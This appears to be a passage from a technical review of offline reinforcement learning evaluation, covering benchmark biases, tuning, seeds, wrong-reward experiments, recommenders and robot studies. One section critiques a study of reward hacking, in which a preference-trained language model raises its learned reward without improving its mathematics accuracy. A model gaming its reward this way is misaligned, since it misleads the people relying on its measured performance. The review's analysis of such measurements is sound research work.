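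In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing new settings or search ranges for every task amounts to proposing a different method for each one. They define a method as an algorithm plus a range for each setting, and these ranges must stay the same across datasets.

### Rankings under a limited evaluation budget

Many users can test a few policies in the real environment. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call the number of policies a user can test this way the online evaluation budget. They assume that the user picks that many trained policies at random, tests them and keeps the best.

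Suppose one method's three settings give returns of 20, 60 and 100, and another's give 70, 75 and 80. The second method has the higher expected return with one test (75 versus 60), but the first has the higher expected return with two (86.7 versus 78.3).

The same reversal occurs in real results. The table shows the expected return on Hopper for several budgets, taken from Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's reanalysis of Qin and colleagues' NeoRL experiments.

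| Method | Settings tried | 1 test | 2 tests | 3 tests | 8 tests | All settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 18 | 24 | 46 | 78 |

CQL earns 30% more than cloning when every setting is tested, but slightly less when at most three are. The last column also favours CQL because CQL had ten times as many settings to choose from. To remove that advantage, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC equal numbers of settings on energy management, share trading and industrial control tasks. Cloning was still competitive with both when only a few settings could be tested.

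Their budget counts the policies tested and assumes that each one's average return is known after the test. Jackson and colleagues count episodes instead, which is closer to the amount of testing a user has to do. They trained 20 policies per algorithm, drawing the settings at random from the ranges in the original papers. They then repeatedly simulated a user who has eight of these policies and runs one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm picks which policy to run next, and the score is the true average return of the policy with the highest estimated return so far.

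None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine D4RL datasets. ReBRAC was best at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL was on four. Both keep the policy close to recorded actions, so their constraints evidently didn't stop them from competing with the other algorithms. But the experiment didn't vary the strength of any constraint while holding everything else fixed, so it can't show how much those constraints reduced return.

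The three model-based methods, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, failed to beat cloning at any budget on any dataset outside the walking and running robots. Their original papers had tested them only on such robots. The ranges of settings that worked there evidently didn't transfer to the other datasets, and a table limited to those robots would not show this failure.

Testing more policies sometimes made the final choice worse. Jackson and colleagues traced this to policies they call distractors, which have a lower average return but a higher maximum. Suppose a steady policy always scores 100, while a distractor scores 105 in 30% of episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 59.5. After one episode each, the user prefers the distractor 30% of the time. With five such distractors, the chance that at least one scores 105 is 83%. Weak penalties may produce more distractors, in which case a small testing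 budget would favour more conservative methods.

### Equal averages, opposite results

A single average can hide where a method loses return. Suppose two methods have these normalized scores.

| Method | Random data | Expert data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| B | 35 | 75 | 55 |

Method A scores about as well as a policy that perfectly imitated each dataset. Judging by B's score, A loses at least 30 points on random data, and less caution might recover some of them. Method B learns from the random data but can't reproduce the expert's behavior, so it might benefit from more caution. A would come out ahead if the benchmark had another expert dataset, and B would if it had another random one.

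The scores that Ni and colleagues compiled include a real example much like this, although they cover no expert data. CQL averages 61.6 and MAPLE, a Bayesian-inspired method, averages 61.3. But on random data CQL scores 14.0 and MAPLE 24.8, while on medium-expert data CQL scores 100.3 and MAPLE 85.9. MAPLE also uses an uncertainty penalty, so this is a comparison of two cautious methods.

The reference expert also affects the size of a gap. On HalfCheetah, a difference of 1,000 units of return is 8.1 points, because the reference expert earns 12,135. With a half-trained reference that earned 5,000, the same difference would be 18.9 points. Changing the reference for one robot also changes how much that robot counts in an average over several. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov divide by the return of the best policy that collected the data, because expecting expert performance from weak data can be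 too optimistic. Their scale makes improvement over current practice easy to read, but a policy that scores 100 may perform far below what the data supports.

A method that scores above 100 may still have lost performance. On Walker2d medium-expert data, CQL scores 109.1 and SUMO, a conservative model-based method, scores 122.8. Measured as a shortfall from 100, CQL's performance cost would be negative, even though SUMO scores 13.7 points higher with the same data.

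### Best checkpoints and few seeds

Some researchers, including Ni and colleagues, report the policy's score at the end of training, and others report the score of the best checkpoint. Reporting the best checkpoint favours unstable methods. Suppose a cautious method's checkpoint scores vary around 65 with a standard deviation of 2, and a less cautious method's vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 10. At a random checkpoint, the cautious method is ahead by 5 points on average. The best of 20 independent checkpoints averages about 68.7 for the cautious method and 78.7 for the other, so the cautious method trails by 10 points.

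This bias is opposite to the one from oracle tuning. Choosing the best penalty for each dataset understates how much performance is lost to conservatism. Choosing the best checkpoint overstates the loss, because it hides late collapses that a penalty might have prevented. A paper that does both could overestimate or underestimate the loss.

Using only a few training runs makes both problems worse. In one experiment, Li and colleagues chose a setting for PSPI, a pessimistic algorithm, because it averaged 101.1 over two runs, but it averaged 58.8 over ten new runs. They suspect that two runs were too few for tuning.

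Detecting a small gap between two methods can take a very large number of runs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points between runs, about what NEUBAY had on its least stable datasets, the difference between two six-run averages has a standard error of 11.5 points. Reducing that to 2.5, so that a 5-point gap equals two standard errors, takes 128 runs per method. With a standard deviation of 2, two runs per method would be enough.

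### Good scores from the wrong rewards

All of these comparisons assume that a high score reflects learning from rewards. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the rewards in 15 D4RL datasets with zeros, random values, or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained several algorithms on the altered data and evaluated the resulting policies using the true reward.

The table shows some results on Hopper for ATAC, a pessimistic actor-critic method. In the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers removed the recorded steps in which the robot falls. The fourth column is therefore the fairer comparison, because it uses the true rewards with the same steps removed.

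| Hopper data | Cloning | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On medium data, every version with wrong rewards beat the version with the right ones and scored far above cloning. Part of the explanation is what Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. They prove that several algorithms, including MOPO, approximately maximise the rewards they are given, subject to staying within the data for the whole episode, if they are sufficiently pessimistic.

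This can teach a robot to walk even if every reward is zero. Suppose the algorithm subtracts 1 for each step outside the data, and the falls have been removed, so a fallen robot is outside the data. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty is about 61 if the robot falls after 50 steps and stays down, about 5 if it falls after 300 steps, and zero if it never falls. The agent therefore learns to stay upright without being rewarded for it. Cloning does not provide this incentive, because it copies each action without regard to where it leads.

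The second part is a bias in the data. On Hopper's medium dataset, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that stays upright the way the recorded episodes do also scores well. Medium-replay data comes from many policies and includes more ways to stay upright, some of them slow. On that dataset, the wrong rewards lowered the score by at least 22 points compared with the fourth column.

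HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so how long an agent survives does not indicate how fast it runs. On the HalfCheetah medium dataset, CQL scored 57.2 with the true rewards and between 42.7 and 43.5 with the wrong ones, close to the 42.5 that Jackson and colleagues measured for behavior cloning. The true rewards added about 14 points, and pessimism without useful rewards scored little better than imitation.

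Li and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, using the true score in the simulator, so some information about the true rewards reached the policies trained on wrong ones. They had at most four settings to choose from, so this probably explains only part of the results, but a user with wrong rewards and no simulator might do worse.

A cautious method can score in the 90s on Hopper medium without using the rewards, so a high score there is weak evidence that the method's caution allowed it to learn from them. The bias may also explain why a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on that dataset while lowering its average on the other eleven. Nobody has tested this explanation by training NEUBAY with wrong rewards.

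Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias of a dataset by

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}})},$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained with each kind of wrong reward. If the lowest of these reaches $\hat J^*$, the bias counts as infinite. Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give 11.8 for Hopper medium and 1.9 for Hopper medium-replay.

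### What each benchmark can reveal

D4RL's datasets vary in quality, which makes them useful for finding where conservatism hurts performance, but good methods score about the same on many of them. On Hopper medium-expert data, 11 of the 16 methods in Ni and colleagues' table score between 105 and 115. This ceiling effect makes a penalty's harm hard to measure, and NEUBAY's score there hardly changed between no penalty and the heaviest one. HalfCheetah's random, medium and medium-replay datasets are more informative because scores on them aren't capped at the level imitation reaches and they have no bias towards long episodes.

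NeoRL's datasets come in several sizes, so researchers can vary the amount of data. But the data are collected narrowly, which makes a small performance gap between conservative and bolder methods hard to interpret. If the data contain no better action, both methods may earn the same return because that information is missing, even if conservatism would hurt performance were it present.

Park and colleagues made harder and larger versions of the kinds of cube, puzzle and maze tasks found in OGBench, a benchmark for reaching many different goals. Copying the robots' random behaviour in OGBench rarely reaches a particular goal, so a method that only imitates the data is easy to spot. The hardest tasks, such as moving eight cubes, have the opposite problem to D4RL's ceiling, because changing the penalty can hardly lower a score of zero. Park and colleagues' two-cube and 16-button versions leave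 more room for scores to rise or fall.

### One algorithm, several implementations

The measured cost also depends on whose code produced the baseline. CORL, a public library of offline RL algorithms, reports that CQL is very sensitive to its settings and didn't give reasonable results until the critic had more hidden layers. Anyone who uses CORL's CQL baseline is therefore testing a larger critic as well as the penalty.

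Li and colleagues tried a similar change that also altered the form of the policy's output. The next table compares their CQL scores on Hopper with those from two other papers.

| Source of the CQL score | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Ni and colleagues | 61.9 | 86.3 | 96.9 |
| Li and colleagues, two hidden layers | 85.0 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Li and colleagues, three hidden layers | 48.0 | 100.3 | 104.7 |
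| Jackson and colleagues | 7.6 | 103.0 | 12.2 |

VIPO scored 107.7 on the medium data, which is 45.8 points above the first CQL baseline, 22.7 above the second and 100.1 above the last. None of these differences isolates the cost of CQL's conservatism.

The lowest scores are probably training failures. Jackson and colleagues report that their implementations match the performance of earlier ones, but their CQL scores 1.4 on Hopper expert data, where behavior cloning scores 109.5. Too much conservatism would have pulled CQL towards the cloned policy, and so towards its much higher score.

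Less visible changes can alter the penalty's effective strength. CORL lists reward scaling among its implementation details, and the same $\alpha$ makes training less conservative when rewards are larger. Two papers can therefore report the same $\alpha$ even though their methods are not equally conservative.

Shared code makes it easier to isolate the effect of one component. Jackson and colleagues built one program with components from several algorithms, then replaced ReBRAC's plain imitation term with IQL's weighted one, which favours better-than-average recorded actions. The new version did better than ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets and worse at every budget on one. Since most of the program stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that copying bad recorded actions had lowered ReBRAC's returns. The new version also had more settings to search, although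 the testing budget was the same.

### A test that would isolate the cost

To isolate the cost of conservatism, researchers would have to run one algorithm from one codebase and change only its penalty. The penalties should run from zero to a value strong enough to reproduce cloning, and the datasets should include several sizes recorded by the same behaviour policy. If $J(\lambda,n)$ is the average final return with penalty $\lambda$ and $n$ recorded steps, the cost of using $\lambda$ is

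$$\max_{\lambda'}J(\lambda',n)-J(\lambda,n).$$

The researchers would also have to state in advance what rule a user would follow to choose $\lambda$. The rule could use only the dataset, for example by raising CQL's $\alpha$ until the Q-values stop diverging, or it could allow a fixed number of test episodes. The formula then gives the loss from following that rule.

NEUBAY's sweep allows a rough version of this calculation at a single data size. Compared with using the best penalty for each dataset, using no penalty throughout scores 6.7 points lower, a fixed penalty of 0.2 scores 6.4 lower, and a fixed penalty of 1 scores 13.7 lower. No penalty and a light fixed penalty therefore perform about equally well on those datasets, and both fall well short of oracle tuning.

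Several controls would make the result more reliable. The researchers should tune the other settings equally at every penalty, because settings chosen with a penalty of zero favour that penalty. After selecting the best penalty, they should estimate its return from new training runs, so that a lucky selection doesn't inflate the estimate. They should also train with wrong rewards to find out how much of each score comes from the survival instinct. Even with these controls, the test, like any penalty sweep, wouldn't measure what the algorithm loses at its best penalty.

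Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle on the standard robot tasks. A sweep over six penalties, three data sizes and ten seeds requires 180 runs per task. Jackson and colleagues timed a million training steps of TD3+BC on one GPU at 3.1 minutes with their code and 42.5 minutes with CORL's. At those speeds, the sweep would take about 9 hours per task with their code and 5 days with CORL's. Testing ten combinations of the other settings at every penalty would take about 4 days with the faster code.

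## Evidence from recommendation, language models and robots

Nearly all the scores so far come from simulators, mostly of walking robots. Recommender systems choose among far more actions, language models produce text, and physical robots face noise, delays and wear that simulators leave out. Of the studies below, only the robot experiments measured results on the real system. The recommendation study used a proxy for users' reactions, and the language-model study used a mathematics benchmark.

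### Recommending from up to a million items

A recommender system sees a context, such as a user's history, recommends an item and receives a reward, such as a click. Researchers call this one-step problem a contextual bandit and refer to the behaviour policy as the logging policy, $\pi_0$. The usual method, inverse propensity scoring (IPS), estimates a new policy's return from $n$ recorded contexts $X_i$, actions $A_i$ and rewards $R_i$:

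$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(A_i|X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i|X_i)}R_i.$$

Training then searches for the policy with the highest estimated value. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) argues that this search is a bigger obstacle than errors in the estimate. In the paper's worst case, one item gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and the policy starts by choosing uniformly. With a million items, gradient ascent stays at least 0.9 below the best value for about the first 20,000 steps. The estimate can also have a huge number of poor local maxima, where the search gets stuck.

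Pessimistic versions subtract a penalty from the IPS term, such as $\frac{\lambda}{n}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, where $\theta$ holds the new policy's parameters and $\theta_0$ the logging policy's. A large enough $\lambda$ gives the objective a single peak, which gradient ascent can find easily. But that peak is close to the logging policy, so the result is too conservative. More data doesn't remove this conflict, because the IPS term doesn't become smoother as $n$ grows. To keep the search easy, $\lambda$ has to grow with $n$, so the penalty stays just as strong.

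Aouali and Sakhi tested this on data from MovieLens (60,000 items), Twitch (200,000) and GoodReads (a million). They used half of each user's history as the context and hid the other half. A recommendation earned a reward of 1 if it was in the hidden half. They also simulated the logging policy, which chose only from the 100 items that best matched the user's history. No user saw these recommendations, and an item that a user would have liked but never came across counted as a failure.

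They compared four kinds of pessimistic objective, each at several penalty strengths, with a simpler objective called clipped local policy improvement (cLPI):

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{R_i}{\max\{\pi_0(A_i|X_i),\tau\}}\log\pi(A_i|X_i).$$

None of the pessimistic objectives beat cLPI at any strength. Aouali and Sakhi show the rewards only as curves, without numbers for the size of the gap. They also don't report how far each learned policy was from the logging policy, so staying too close to the logging policy is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the low rewards.

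The winning objective is itself conservative. Without the weights, it is behaviour cloning, and with unlimited data its best policy never chooses an item that the logging policy never chooses. The threshold $\tau$ also acts as a penalty strength by reducing the weight on rare items. With unlimited data, cLPI ranks items by their average reward times $\pi_0/\max\{\pi_0,\tau\}$. The table applies this formula to three actions from one of the paper's examples, with average rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The logging policy chooses them 0.2%, 0.3% and 99.5% of the time.

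| $\tau$ | Score of the 0.9 action | Score of the 0.7 action | Score of the 0.2 action | Reward of the top-ranked action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

In another experiment, they restricted the policy to the 100 items available to the logging policy, which raised rewards and made training more stable for both IPS and cLPI. This strict constraint excludes almost the entire catalogue but lets the policy reorder the remaining items. It also makes the search much easier by cutting the worst-case delay from 20,000 steps to about two. The results therefore support staying within the set of items the logging policy tried, but count against staying close to its probabilities.

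The best evidence that the search matters comes from comparing two methods, OffCEM and POTEC, whose objectives have the same ideal solution. OffCEM searches over individual items, while POTEC searches over 2,000 clusters and lets a reward model pick the item within each cluster. POTEC consistently achieved higher returns. Pessimistic methods may therefore lose some return on such problems because the search fails, which a weaker penalty would not fix and might make worse.

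Aouali's doctoral thesis, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, makes the same argument in a chapter with nearly the same title, so it isn't independent support. Another chapter develops pessimistic objectives and reports good results for them. Its guarantee requires more data the further the best policy's parameters are from those the penalty favours, so this kind of pessimism is most attractive when the two are close.

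### Language models trained on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, in which one answer $y_w$ is preferred to another, $y_l$. A frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes the place of the behaviour policy. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}}.$$

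A larger coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference because the model has to move less to fit a preference. To bring $\sigma$ to 0.9, the model must multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $9^{1/\beta}$, relative to the reference. That factor is about 1,200 at $\beta=0.31$, 9 at $\beta=1$ and 2.5 at $\beta=2.379$.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, used these three values to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, and then continued training each version online. The model answered problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and received its reward from three smaller models trained to predict preferences. The researchers separately checked how often its answers were correct.

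They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model raises its learned reward without getting better at the task. At each step they divided the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the second ratio from the first. They called this difference the Goodhart gap and added up its positive values over the run to measure the extent of reward hacking.

| $\beta$ | Damage | Average disagreement between reward models |
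|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with $\beta$, and Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with $p<0.05$. But a rank test on three points can't reach that significance, because three values have only six possible orders, and a perfectly increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. The table also has no error bars.

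The paper's method of calculating damage is a more serious problem. It adds about $1.2\times10^{-7}$ to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the gap falls to about −3 million at some steps. The most likely cause is a first batch with no correct answers, because a later accuracy of 36% divided by $1.2\times10^{-7}$ is about 3 million. Any later step with a correct answer would then have a huge negative gap, which counts as zero damage. The least conservative model's low damage score may therefore come from this division rather than less reward hacking. The paper also describes the gap as negative throughout, which would make the damage zero in all three runs.

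The experiment doesn't isolate offline conservatism either. The same $\beta$ scales a penalty during online training that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the three runs differ in both the offline and online stages.

The paper's proposed explanation is that a high $\beta$ makes the model's answers less varied and leads it to answers that the reward models score unreliably. However, the measured entropy, a standard measure of variety, was almost the same for all three models (0.81 to 0.82). The paper's proof also contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The ideal DPO policy gives the better answer a probability of 96% at $\beta=0.31$ and 60% at $\beta=2.379$, so the more conservative policy gives more varied answers.

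Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three settings and one model family. They also fit a three-parameter curve to the three results and use it to recommend keeping $\beta$ below 1.082. A curve with three parameters can pass exactly through three points whether or not it describes the real relationship. The 1.082 limit also depends on an arbitrary rule, since it is where the curve reaches 1.5 times the lowest damage.

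This result is weak evidence that conservative training makes a policy harder to improve later. Even if it were reliable, it couldn't show how much performance DPO's conservatism gave up offline, which is the kind of loss measured on simulated robots. The paper measures the damage during online training and doesn't report the three models' GSM8K accuracies before that training.

### Physical robots

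In *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) compared behaviour cloning with three offline RL methods on a real robot arm. Two of them, IQL and advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), train their policies by weighted imitation. The researchers added an imitation term to the third, MOReL. They did not test CQL or TD3+BC. In total, they recorded more than 6,500 trajectories over more than 800 hours of robot time.

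The training data came from hand-written controllers, because random or half-trained policies can damage a robot. These controllers were already good, which limited how much any method could improve on them. Their average scores were 96% of the theoretical maximum for reaching a position, 95% for lifting a glass lid, 82% for sliding it and 76% for picking it up and placing it elsewhere.

Some offline RL methods still beat cloning on particular tasks when the data was plentiful and good. The advantage was more general when the task required something the data barely covered. In one test, Zhou and colleagues removed every sliding episode that started with the lid in the central part of the table, then tested the robot there as well as on the left and right. In another, they trained on fixed goals and tested on goals that moved along circles, squares and numerals. They also found that offline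 RL could use recordings of other tasks, sometimes outperforming the best policy trained on the target task alone.

Conservatism therefore didn't reduce these methods to imitation. But small differences between them are uncertain because each policy had only 12 trials. If two policies had true success rates of 70% and 90%, the measured difference would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. The researchers repeated the training with two more random seeds for the policies behind their main conclusions.

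In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) tested CQL and other algorithms on the TriFinger, a robot with three arms that move a cube inside a bowl-shaped arena. They trained expert policies in simulation, ran them on six real robots and recorded 16 hours of pushing, or 3,840 episodes, for each dataset. The next table gives the percentage of successful pushes on the real robots, averaged over five training runs. A push succeeded if the cube ended within 2 cm of its target. CRR is critic-regularised regression, another form of weighted imitation.

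| Data | Success in the data | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Half as much expert data | 92 | 66 | 78 | 76 | 70 | 48 |
| The same half plus weaker, noisy data | 51 | 48 | 84 | 69 | 68 | 14 |
| Policies from various stages of training | 49 | 29 | 30 | 61 | 66 | 2 |

The three weighted-imitation methods matched or beat cloning on every dataset, usually by more when the data included poor behaviour. The datasets in the second and third rows contain the same expert episodes, so comparing them shows the effect of adding weaker ones. Cloning fell from 66% to 48%, while CRR rose from 78% to 84%, a change no larger than the variation between runs. CRR's 84% is 8 points below the expert's success rate, so by that standard, staying close to recorded actions reduced its performance only slightly.

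CQL did worse than cloning on all four datasets. As with the human demonstrations in simulated manipulation, too much imitation can't explain this. CQL failed to learn with its default settings, so Gürtler and colleagues tuned it on simulated expert data. It still succeeded only 3% of the time on that dataset, compared with 83% for cloning. A training failure seems a much more likely cause than an overly strong penalty.

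The other methods used default settings, so their scores are closer than most D4RL results to what a user without a simulator could expect. But CRR, a weighted imitation method, succeeded 9% of the time on the simulated version of the dataset from various training stages, while cloning succeeded 53% of the time. On the harder task of lifting and turning the cube, learned policies fell much further short of the expert on real hardware than in simulation. Neither robot study varied the strength of a penalty while keeping the rest of the method fixed.

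Cloning did better in a competition on the TriFinger robots. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) concluded that cloning could outperform more elaborate offline RL algorithms when entrants filtered the recordings and augmented them with altered copies. Filtering can remove the kind of weak episodes that hurt cloning in the benchmark, and if it selects episodes by return, it also gives cloning some of the reward information.
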